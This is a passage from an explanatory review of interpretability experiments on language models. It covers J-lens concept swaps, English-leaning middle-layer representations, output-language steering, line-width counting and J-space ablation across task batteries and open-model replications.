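The function vector encoded the format of its prompts as well as the relation. A vector from French prompts made the model produce a French antonym, and one from multiple-choice prompts made it produce the bracket that opens an answer such as "(a)". Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so the vectors partly encoded a general signal for "foreign language". Across relations and models, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

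However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They can apparently strengthen a relation that is already present but not introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models do form abstract relations but answer mainly through heads that mix the relation with its format. The experiments do not show whether the concept heads recognise the relation for the function heads to carry out or are a backup that the model rarely needs.

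This seems to conflict with the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where synonym features from an English prompt produced French and Chinese synonyms. The results differ possibly because the Claude researchers selected individual features for the operation and left the language features alone, while a function vector contains everything its heads write, including any signal about the language. Changing only the operation or only the language may therefore depend on how finely researchers can separate the parts of a model's activity, as well as on whether the model represents them separately.

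### English in the middle layers

A swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises the possibility that even a concept shared between languages has a representation closer to one of them. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers exchanged the coordinates of these two English words for those of "long" and "longer", as they had exchanged spider for ant, the answer changed to 长 ("long").

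The J-lens also showed the word "Chinese". The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and keeps a record of the language it must translate into. This was a single example, but similar swaps had some success in Nanda's replication on Qwen.

The swap shows that directions with English labels can control a Chinese answer. It is less clear whether the directions themselves are English, because the J-lens can describe an activation only in words from the model's vocabulary. Even a language-neutral concept of bigness would appear under some language's word for it. A useful test would be to swap the directions for 大 and 长 while the model answers in English. If that worked equally well, it would be evidence that the directions are language-neutral.

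The idea of an English stage comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a model whose training data was about 90% English. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower" before the last layers gave 花. In the largest, 80-layer version, neither language stood out in the first 40 layers. English then led until layer 70, and Chinese led in the last ten.

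Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because so much of its training text was English. They rejected the simpler explanation that the model translates everything into English and back, because during the English stage most of the activation pointed away from the directions for output words in any language.

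Later work is divided on how large a role English plays. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued for a stronger role. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to look for the English equivalent of each word. In Mandarin, they found it for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the models, and 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but articles and prepositions rarely did in Aya or Llama.

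Their steering results are harder to explain with a neutral code. Steering vectors made from English sentences were generally better at making a model write about a given topic in French or German than vectors made from sentences in the target language. If the code were fully neutral, the source language should hardly matter. But the models work best in English, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a shared concept. The gain from averaging over languages is consistent with this, since averaging would also reduce noise.

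Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, showed that the amount of English detected in a model's activations depends on the method used. They compared three methods on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found a good deal of English with the logit lens. With the tuned lens they mostly found the language of the task, possibly because of how that lens is trained. The third method matched each activation to the language whose typical activations it most resembled, and it also detected much less English than the logit lens.

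English was also less prominent in more multilingual models. In translations between other languages, it was prominent in Llama 2 7B, less so in Aya 23 8B and least in Apertus 8B. Bayazit and colleagues used no interventions and say they cannot tell which method best reflects the model's computation. Their results still weaken any claim about English that rests on the logit lens alone, as much of the 2024 and 2025 evidence does.

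Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested the role of English more directly in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training models on different mixtures of languages. Models trained without English developed the same kind of shared space as the others, with language-specific processing in the later layers. English is therefore not necessary for a shared space, although a model trained mostly on English may still develop one that is biased towards English.

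Similarity between activations can't show how far a model's shared representation leans toward English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in R1-Qwen-32B, activations for widely used languages resembled the English ones more than activations for rarer languages did. The paper interprets this as a reasoning pathway centred on English. But the same pattern would appear if all the languages the model knows well converged on a language-neutral representation, since English is one of them.

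The patching experiments don't rule out an English-leaning code either. If a model turned every language's word for "book" into something close to the English one, averaging over languages would still work. Körner and colleagues kept English out of their source prompts, but the model could still have used it internally. The two readings are therefore compatible, and the evidence fits a shared code that leans towards English to a degree that depends on the training data.

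In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of the lean toward English appeared near the output. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on features specific to those languages. Schut and colleagues found a similar default when they blended a model's activations for the same fact in two languages. The models showed no significant loss of accuracy, but they tended to state the fact in English.

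## Edits that change answers but leave fluent writing alone

A model needs the information that a story is in Spanish both to continue the story and to answer a question about which language it is in. If a swap changes the answer but leaves the Spanish prose intact, the two tasks must draw that information from different places inside the model. Anthropic's researchers tested this with the language of a passage and then with the width of its lines.

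### One passage, four tasks

The researchers gave the model a short prose passage whose language was obvious but never stated, along with one of four tasks. They then swapped the J-lens direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French":

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
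|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer a question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Answers to other questions that depended on the language changed in the same way. The word for "hello" went from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro went from "Peseta" to "Franc". Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to both kinds of question on essentially every trial, but it hardly changed the continuations or the detection of the inserted sentence.

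Only the swap showed that the model was not using the word "Spanish" to continue the passage. The J-lens readouts alone would have suggested that it was, because the language's name appeared in them about equally often in all four tasks.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares continuing the passage to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. Models get enormous practice at continuing text and, on this view, can do it without the J-space. The researchers call such processing "automatic", but they also suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. Under that definition, calling a task automatic restates the result without explaining it.

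The swap also left the activations on the passage unedited, so the model could still use attention to look back at activations that indicated Spanish while writing the continuation. It could have done the same when naming the language, and it answered "French" anyway, so the tasks seem to rely on different information. But the experiment shows only that the continuation doesn't need the copy of the language information at the question tokens. Swapping the language throughout the passage would be a harder test.

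The inserted sentence is weaker evidence, because a model that mistook Spanish for French and French for Spanish would still find two languages in the passage and answer "Yes". A more informative test would check whether the swap makes the model wrongly answer "Yes" for a passage that is entirely Spanish.

### A line width that appears only on request

The line-width experiment avoids the problem of unedited text because its swap covered every token. Emails and source code often have lines of a fixed width, so a model that continues them has to keep track of how many characters fit. The researchers showed the model a short passage of this kind and replaced the J-lens directions for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69:

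| Task | Tokens where the J-lens showed numbers | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right column | Line breaks in the same place |
| State the character count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The results were similar across eleven passages. The first-letter task is the most convincing because, as in the spider example, the model never writes the new concept, so it must have used the count in a further step.

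The unchanged line breaks are less informative than the unchanged Spanish, because the count entered the J-space only when a question required it, while the word "Spanish" was present in every task, including the two that didn't use it. If neither number is present, a swap exchanges almost nothing, so the line break should stay where it is. A stronger test would add a number direction during the continuation, at the strength it normally has when the model answers a question about the count.

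Other properties of text behave like the count. The researchers tried one example each for British or American spelling, formality, tone, and whether the next clause would be singular or plural. The property's name appeared in the J-lens at few or no tokens when the model only had to predict the next word, and at several when it had to name the property. The model's writing followed the property in both cases, for instance by using "colour" after British spellings. The researchers made no swaps here, so these examples don't show whether the model uses the names that appear.

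### Where the line count is

The model must represent the count in some other form to break lines correctly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found this representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

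Position on this curve represents the count, so neighbouring counts have similar activations. Another curve represents the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve to align it with the other, which produces a strong match when the line is nearly full. The model then combines its estimate of the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next.

In one example, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the current one had reached 42 with the words "also called". Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, so the model wrote it. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model started a new line. The researchers then changed the count the model was working with:

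*h*′ = *h* − (average activation at count 42) + (average activation at count *c*)

They made this edit at three early layers and the last two tokens. Changing *c* changed whether the model broke the line, and editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to have this effect. In a separate test, ablating these dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere.

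Routine line-breaking therefore depends on a representation that researchers can edit, but swapping number words doesn't change it. The representation forms in the first few layers, long before the middle band, and is a curve rather than a set of directions tied to words. Claude 3.5 Haiku is older than the models in Anthropic's J-lens swaps, so the claim that those models count the same way is an inference. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* makes it more plausible, because it found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in open models that respond to particular positions in a line. It also found that automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

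### Grammar outside the J-space

Anthropic's researchers also examined what kinds of features lie outside the J-space. They used the J-lens to score every vocabulary word against the writing vector of each feature in a million-feature SAE. They counted a feature as aligned with the J-space if a few words scored far above the rest. Most features had no such words. The least aligned were mostly syntactic or bookkeeping features, such as one for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The aligned share peaked at about 15% of features, after the researchers excluded those that simply trigger a particular next word.

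This fits the idea that the model processes grammar outside the J-space, but the method partly guarantees the result. No single word means "first digit of a page range", so that feature would score as unaligned no matter how many parts of the model use it.

Another of their experiments provides more direct evidence. They told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. They measured the J-lens strength of "past" and the output of a linear probe for tense, with the probe's J-space component removed. They did the same for parts of speech, capital letters and programming languages, with 24 examples of each.

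The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. A sentence written in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The model therefore represents tense along a direction largely separate from the one for the word "past". The researchers didn't edit the tense direction, so they haven't shown that the model uses it to write.

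Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, propose a more general separation between meaning and grammar. They rank directions by how much the rows of the unembedding matrix vary along them, so "variance" describes the output vocabulary, not the activations. Moving an activation along a high-variance direction tends to change the scores of many tokens.

In most of the 17 models they studied, concept directions lay more in the low-variance part of the space than random directions did. To locate syntax, they trained classifiers to identify each word's part of speech from either the top or the bottom 10% of directions:

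| Model | Accuracy, high-variance directions | Accuracy, low-variance directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.8% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.2% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.2% | 58.6% |

Syntax was easier to read from the high-variance directions in six of the eight models, but the two Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse. Changing the cutoff to 5% or 20% didn't remove the reversal. Qwen 3 4B followed the majority on English text but reversed on Chinese text, so the pattern depends on the language as well as the model. The differences are small. Classifiers that used every direction reached 78–86%, so part-of-speech information is spread widely.

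If syntax sits mainly in high-variance directions, adding a concept there should harm fluency more than adding it in low-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues tested this by splitting each concept vector into a high-variance and a low-variance part and adding one at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. Both Llama models they tested showed the same pattern, but Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not. The researchers chose which steering strengths to report after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence further.

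The division in the title is also cleaner than the one the study found. Of the study's 27 concepts, 16 were grammatical contrasts, such as a verb and its past tense. Their directions were skewed towards the low-variance part of the space about as much as those for contrasts in meaning, such as male and female. The study therefore gives no reason to think that edits to concept directions can't change grammar.

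### Directions that switch the output language

The model continued in Spanish after the swap because it didn't rely on the copy of the information that the researchers had edited. Other directions could still control the language of the output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) searched for them in seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families. For each pair of languages, the method runs a model on at least 10,000 translated sentence pairs and stores the activations at the last token. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions along which these activations vary, and Srivastav picks the one that best separates the two languages. The edit is ordinary steering along this direction, with strength scaled to the average distance between the two languages.

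In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while the random control left it at 86.6%. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and between Chinese and Spanish. The best layers varied by model, language pair and direction.

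Steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it in every model where Srivastav compared the two. The gap was largest in Qwen 3.5 9B, where 82.5% of outputs steered towards English were in the right language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese. Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent imbalance.

Ablating the direction in the early or middle layers of Qwen 3.5 2B left the output almost as Chinese as before. Only ablating it at the last layer had a large effect, cutting the share of Chinese output to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is one useful part of a more distributed representation of language.

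Srivastav used 200 school-level science questions in English to test whether the content survived. Without steering, Qwen 3.5 2B answered 92% correctly. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98% of the questions and answered 80.5% correctly. Much of the drop came from badly formatted answers, since 92.5% of the 174 valid answers were correct. With strong steering, every response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

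Moderate steering thus did roughly the opposite of Anthropic's swap, changing the language and leaving most answers intact. Of 18 responses that steering switched from Chinese to English, 72% preserved the original facts, as judged by a language model.

Other methods can also control the output language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) switched the language by steering SAE features and reports that the meaning was preserved. *LangFIR* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a simple difference of means steered language better than more complex methods. It also describes work in which ablating the features for one language harmed performance in that language but not in others. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that adding a language vector at every token made predictions worse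 on text in other languages. To address this, it added the vector only at tokens where the features of the language being replaced were active.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the directions come from different measurements. The J-lens direction for "Spanish" is the one that makes the model more likely to write the word "Spanish", which rarely appears in a story written in Spanish. Srivastav's direction separates text in one language from text in another.

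*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests another reason a swap might fail to change the language. It found that activations for English, Chinese and Greek text lie in separate basins, regions where the model amplifies small disturbances relatively little. Adding an English-to-Chinese vector at layer 16 often made the next token Chinese. If the basins work as described, an edit has to move the activation from one basin to another, and swapping the names of two languages may not push it far enough or in the right direction.

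### The same tests in other models

Anthropic's two swap experiments used only 19 passages in total and tested only Claude models. *JLence*, the independent reproduction run on a laptop, tried the Spanish-to-French swap on two Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 2 9B. After the swap, these models named the language as French, as Claude did, but they also continued the text in fluent French. *JLence* therefore found no separation in these models between answering a question about the language and writing in it.

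The developer suggests that the separation appears only in much larger models. That is possible, but the developer's edits may also have been less precise than Anthropic's. In Gemma 2 9B, swapping France for China also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, so the swap evidently affected more than the concept of France. The choice of tokens to edit could matter too, since Anthropic did not apply the swap to the passage. The failed replication is the work of one developer, so it is a reason for caution but not a refutation.

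Research on larger open models has not yet settled the question. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B described in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* covered other experiments. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied the same model and two smaller ones that pass each activation through the same layers repeatedly. They tested language and line width only by checking whether the J-lens showed the relevant word, without swapping anything.

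In Qwen, the name of the passage's language was always among the top five J-lens words when the task required it and never when it didn't. In Claude, by contrast, the name was present either way and only its use changed. The line count barely appeared in Qwen, even when the model had to state it. In Ouro-2.6B, one of the looped models, the J-lens showed the count in every case when the question required it and in 9% of cases when it didn't, much as in Claude.

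Training can also change when a word appears. In the original Ouro-2.6B, the language's name was somewhat easier to read when the task needed it. Wang and Reid found that this difference disappeared in a version trained further on reasoning examples, where the name was always readable. The line count still appeared mainly when the task asked for it.

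## Removing the active concepts: what survives and what is lost

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a concept in advance and then swapped or deleted it. Anthropic's researchers also tried a cruder edit that deletes whichever concepts are strongest in the J-space at each token. If reasoning depends on these concepts and routine text prediction doesn't, the edit should damage reasoning and leave routine prediction mostly intact.

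### Deleting ten directions at every token

The ablation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text without edits and list the ten likeliest next tokens at each position.
2. Run it again, stopping at the first layer to be edited. At each position, find the ten J-lens directions that are most strongly active, leaving out any whose token is on the list.
3. Set the activation's component along each of those directions to zero.
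4. Continue to the next layer and repeat, until the end of the chosen range of layers.

The exception in step 2 is needed because deleting the J-lens direction for "8" could stop the model from answering "8" even if the reasoning behind the answer were intact. With the exception, the edit can delete "spider" but not "8". The exception is imperfect because J-lens directions overlap. Deleting "eight", for example, would probably weaken "8" as well.

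Ablation leaves in place any answer the model has already worked out and any intermediate concept that is also a likely next word. It also leaves the weaker J-lens directions and everything outside the J-space, which is most of the activation. Nanda adds in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that J-lens directions are approximate, so ablating one removes only a fraction of the concept. If the model can still do a task after the ablation, the task may not depend on the J-space, or what remains may be enough.

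The researchers used light, medium and heavy versions of the removal, which differ only in the range of layers they edit. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range. Random directions are a weak control, as they are for other J-lens edits.

The first test of the ablation used the 50 two-step questions from the swap experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of them correctly. Ablation reduced its accuracy significantly, and the heavy version brought it close to zero. On documents like those in the training data, the ablation changed the model's top prediction much less often.

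### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then gave the ablated Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks, and used an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as a reference point:

| Task | Form of the answer | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | One of the listed options | Little or none |
| Odd one out | One of the listed items | Little or none |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Words copied from the passage | Little or none |
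| Sentiment | A label | Little or none |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | A label | Little or none |
| Two-step questions | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
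| Summarising | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Writing a sonnet | Free | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K), answered directly | A number | Much larger loss than with written steps |
| The same problems with written steps | Working, then a number | Much smaller loss than with direct answers |

Performance on the first five tasks stayed at or near normal even under heavy ablation. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the model can still parse text, classify it and copy from it, but can no longer build an abstract description of the context and write something that depends on that description.

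Dehaene and colleagues, whose theory of consciousness inspired the experiments, describe the result as a selective loss of flexible reasoning that leaves most basic capacities intact. Anthropic reports in its summary for general readers that the ablated model "still interacted normally", and lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The trivia result contradicts the claim about facts, at least when the model has to produce the fact itself. The ablated model also translates and summarises worse than Haiku 4.5, so it has lost more than multi-step reasoning.

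### Why translation fails and odd-one-out survives

The ability to pick the odd one out of four words survived the ablation, but the ability to translate a sentence did not. This is surprising because picking the odd one out requires a model to find a category that the other three words share, and that category is an unstated, abstract concept of the kind the ablation should remove. Translation seems more routine, and models get a lot of practice at it.

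Translation may fail because the ablation deletes the meaning of the words being translated. In the example with 小, swapping the directions for English words changed Sonnet 4.5's Chinese answer. If translation relies on similar directions, ablating them would remove that meaning, however much practice the model has had at translating. The exception protects only the likely next tokens, which are in the target language. One could test this explanation by comparing translation into English with translation out of it. Translation into English should survive better, because the protected tokens would then include the English words.

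The form of the answer may matter for odd-one-out. The five tasks that survived all let the model choose from a few options or copy from the text, while the seven that fell below Haiku 4.5 all required it to produce the answer itself. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance suffered only on TriviaQA. A faint trace of a concept may be enough for the model to choose among four options but too weak for it to pick one word from its whole vocabulary.

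The exception for likely next tokens may also protect some tasks more than others. In sentiment classification, the concept the model must work out, such as "positive", is also a likely next token, so the ablation leaves it alone at the position where the model answers. The candidates in odd-one-out tasks are likely next tokens too. The intermediate concept in a two-step question usually isn't, so the ablation can remove it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answers to trivia questions are also likely next tokens.

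The sonnet result fits the rhyme experiment, in which the planned rhyme was in the J-space from the start of the line. At that point the rhyme was probably not among the ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation could remove it before the model had used it.

The battery therefore supports the claim that the model lost the ability to produce content that depends on a nameable concept, whether or not the task involves much reasoning. This is narrower than the claim that the model lost reasoning and kept routine processing. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, which would complicate the narrower claim too.

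### Arithmetic on the page

Written steps help because without them, Claude's intermediate results exist only in its activations. For example, if Claude answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, an ablation that deletes 21 before the model has doubled it removes the number needed for the next step.

If the model instead writes "4 + 17 = 21", the exception protects 21 because it is a likely next token when the model writes it. After that, 21 is part of the text and enters the model at the first layer whenever the model reads it back. The ablation doesn't change the text or the earliest layers. Each further step needs only one operation on numbers already written down.

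Anthropic's researchers interpret the result as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Nanda gives a similar account of written reasoning in general. A model can carry out only a limited number of steps before producing a token, so writing down intermediate results is useful.

The advantage may also have a simpler explanation. Each written step is easier than the whole problem, so a damaged model should do better on it regardless of the type of damage. Deleting the written intermediate results, or replacing them with wrong ones, would help separate the two explanations.

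### Fluent text that loses its context

In ordinary documents, the ablation changed some predictions more than others. In one of four examples that Anthropic's researchers picked out, the prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The intact model inferred the nationality from the surrounding text and used it to predict the next word. With the ten strongest directions removed, the model still gave a plausible continuation, but it reflected what usually follows in such passages rather than what this one implied.

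The other examples depended on the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech, and whether a passage treated an imaging technique as a diagnostic tool or as physics. The directions deleted in these examples often stood for words related to what the model had inferred. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the effect, so we can't tell from them how often it happens.

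Nanda's team found something similar in Qwen 3.6 27B with a different edit. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the J-lens showed phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") on sentences whose genre or purpose was unclear. The team steered the model away from the directions for four of these phrases. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun, while the steered model praised the egg in good English as a "nutritional powerhouse".

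The team generated 50 responses to each of six prompts and found that steering away from these directions made the model recognise the context less often. These results are preliminary. The team chose prompts on which the phrases were prominent and used the strongest steering that left the model coherent. They scored only responses that were coherent and on topic, so the scores can't show how often the edit made responses incoherent or off topic. Ablating the directions instead of steering away from them had little effect, which fits Nanda's view that ablation removes only part of a concept.

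### Descriptions of experience

Ablation also changes how models write about experience. Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness. They removed the ten strongest directions at each token, only between 38% and 54% of the way through the model. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers in the language of sensation and feeling. After the ablation, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but its tone was detached and mechanical.

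To measure the change, the researchers had Opus 4.6 answer three yes-or-no questions about the language of each response, then averaged the answers. Across five prompts, the ablation sharply reduced this score in all three models. Matched controls, which changed the activations by the same amount at the same layers and tokens, left the score near its usual level, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect.

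The researchers also tried several variations:

- When they asked direct questions, such as what it is like to be the model right now, the score fell by less. An earlier message in these conversations had encouraged the model to speak openly.
- When they asked the model to describe a person opening a letter from someone not heard from in years, or waiting by the phone for dreaded news, the score fell just as it had for the model's descriptions of itself. The responses were still detailed and still about the person, but they read more like logs of events.
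- When they asked for short stories, experiential language became rarer and the rated quality fell only slightly. The rubric reserved its top marks for vivid writing and gave 5 out of 10 to stories that were "competent but flat", so even the small fall may partly reflect missing feeling rather than worse prose.

The result for imagined people matters most for interpretation. The ablation had the same effect on descriptions of them as on the model's descriptions of itself, so it more likely affects a general ability or inclination to write about experience than access to some inner state, and the result is not evidence that the model has experiences.

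An even simpler explanation is that deleting a word's J-lens direction may just make that word rarer later in the text. The direction for "feeling" makes a model more likely to write "feeling" now or later, and the exception protects only words that the model is about to write. Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words in 58% of cases, counting every token of the narration at every edited layer. The figures for "thoughts", "feeling" and "conscious" were 23%, 17% and 7%. Anthropic's researchers point out that these words were much less common among the model's likely next tokens than in the J-space. This shows that the J-space doesn't merely repeat the next word, but the ablation could still affect later vocabulary.

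### When the writing breaks down

The responses stayed fluent partly because the researchers kept the edit small. Removing more than ten directions, or editing later layers, tended to make them incoherent. With Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, responses became less coherent before their content changed noticeably, so the researchers found no setting that changed the content while keeping the writing good.

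The fourteen tasks don't show whether the model can still write fluent long prose under the heavy ablation that reduced two-step reasoning almost to zero. The best evidence of fluent long prose comes from a narrow range of early layers in the middle band. The grammar task doesn't test this ability, since the model only judges sentences and doesn't write them.

Comparing next-token predictions on ordinary documents does not show whether the edited model can write a coherent page on its own. In that comparison, the model always continued from sound, existing text and never from its own mistakes. When it has to write the whole page, even a small error rate per token could add up to a muddled result.

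### Tests on open models

*JLence*, the laptop reproduction, looked for the same selective loss in small models and did not find it. It removed the strongest J-lens directions at each token from Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as they generated text. Reasoning held up or even improved, because the edit suppressed a habit of printing blanks to fill in, as on an exam sheet. The 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted into multilingual gibberish on the automatic tasks. In both models, removing the same number of random directions did at least as much damage.

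For Gemma 2 9B, the developer used a different edit, which removed the same 40 dimensions everywhere instead of choosing new directions for each token:

| What the edit removed | Change in multi-step reasoning | Change in automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space directions | −35.6% | −17.4% |
| An equally large random set | −31.8% | −42.9% |

The developer concludes that the edit isn't selective, since removing the J-space directions and removing random ones hurt reasoning about equally. But removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic tasks, while removing random ones hurt automatic tasks more. This is a weak version of the pattern in Claude, and it comes from one model and a cruder edit, so it provides little evidence either way.

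Wang and Reid ran a closer test on Qwen3.6-27B and two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. They started from questions that each model had answered correctly and counted how many answers survived:

| What the edit removed | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept the question was about | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
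| The ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed each activation | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten random J-lens directions | 97% | 88% | 93% |

In every model, removing the ten chosen directions clearly did more damage than removing ten random ones. In Qwen, however, removing all ten did only slightly more damage than removing only the concept the question was about, and nearly two-thirds of the answers survived. In Claude, heavy ablation left almost no correct answers to two-step questions. Several differences between the tests could explain these different results. Wang and Reid picked directions by how well they jointly reconstructed the activation rather than by how strongly each was active. They also edited Qwen only up to 75% of its depth, and the concept each question was about appeared in the prompt.

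The looped models may have collapsed partly because of the size of the edit. Fifty J-lens directions accounted for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's activations and 10.2% in Huginn's, but only 4.3% in Qwen's, so removing the best ten probably takes away more of the activation in the looped models. Removing random directions takes away little in any model, so comparing against it can't correct for this difference.

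A result from Ouro, which passes each activation through its layers four times, helps justify removing several directions at once. When Wang and Reid removed only the question's concept, and only during the second pass, all 42 answers survived because the later passes rebuilt the concept. When they removed ten directions during the same pass, only 6 answers survived. Removing a single concept can therefore make a model seem less dependent on the J-space than it is.

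Wang and Reid measured what the models lost but not whether they could still write. Nanda's replication on Qwen didn't include the fourteen-task battery. Other kinds of edit give clearer evidence of selective loss on open models. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), for example, removing one or two dimensions chosen for logical inference impaired performance on that task.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* reports the sharpest separation between what is lost and what survives. Its small models were built with a shared workspace that could be turned off. With the workspace on, they correctly answered 98% of the questions that required combining information from different places and 99% of those that didn't. Turning it off lowered accuracy by 69–78 percentage points on the questions that required combining information and by at most 2.3 points on the others.

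With the workspace off, the models answered only 21–27% of the combining questions correctly. The best possible guesser would have scored 46–53% using only the information still available to them. The models had come to rely on the workspace so heavily that, without it, they did worse than the remaining information allowed. The same could be true of Sonnet 4.5. If so, its near-zero score on two-step questions would reflect how much it depends on the deleted directions but understate how much useful information remained.

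## Do reasoning and language ability come apart?

Deleting the strongest J-space directions removed nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's two-step reasoning but left it able to predict most ordinary text. Neuropsychologists call such a result a single dissociation and interpret it cautiously, because the lost ability may just have been easier to disrupt. For example, a tired person can chat normally but fail at mental arithmetic, which doesn't show that the brain has a separate arithmetic system that tires first.

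### Single and double dissociation

Suppose that language and reasoning both depend on one resource, *r*, and that every edit lowers it:

language score = *f*(*r*)

reasoning score = *g*(*r*)

Both scores rise with *r*. If language needs only a little of the resource and reasoning needs a lot, a moderate edit will ruin reasoning and barely affect language. A single resource can therefore explain what happened to Claude.

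Suppose edit A leaves a model with better language than edit B does, while edit B leaves it with better reasoning. If both abilities rose and fell with a single quantity *r*, then *r* would have to be higher after A to explain the language scores and higher after B to explain the reasoning scores. This pattern, called a double dissociation, rules out a single scale of damage. The two abilities could still rely on mostly the same components, as long as each needs some part that the other doesn't.

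Without a second edit, researchers can at least match tasks for difficulty. If damage leaves each step of reasoning correct 60% of the time, and the steps fail independently, accuracy will be 60% on one-step questions and 36% on two-step questions, solely because of the extra step. A fair test would pair a reasoning task with a language task on which performance drops equally under a nonspecific disturbance, such as random noise, and then check whether the J-space ablation reduces performance on one more than the other. Anthropic's researchers report no such matching for their fourteen tasks.

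Their comparison with an intact Haiku 4.5 offers some evidence that reasoning and language ability can be separated. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 scored far below Haiku on translation and writing sonnets but kept nearly its full score on exam questions, where a smaller model would be expected to score somewhat lower. A general loss of ability doesn't easily explain this pattern, although the tasks also differed in whether the model chose an answer or wrote one.

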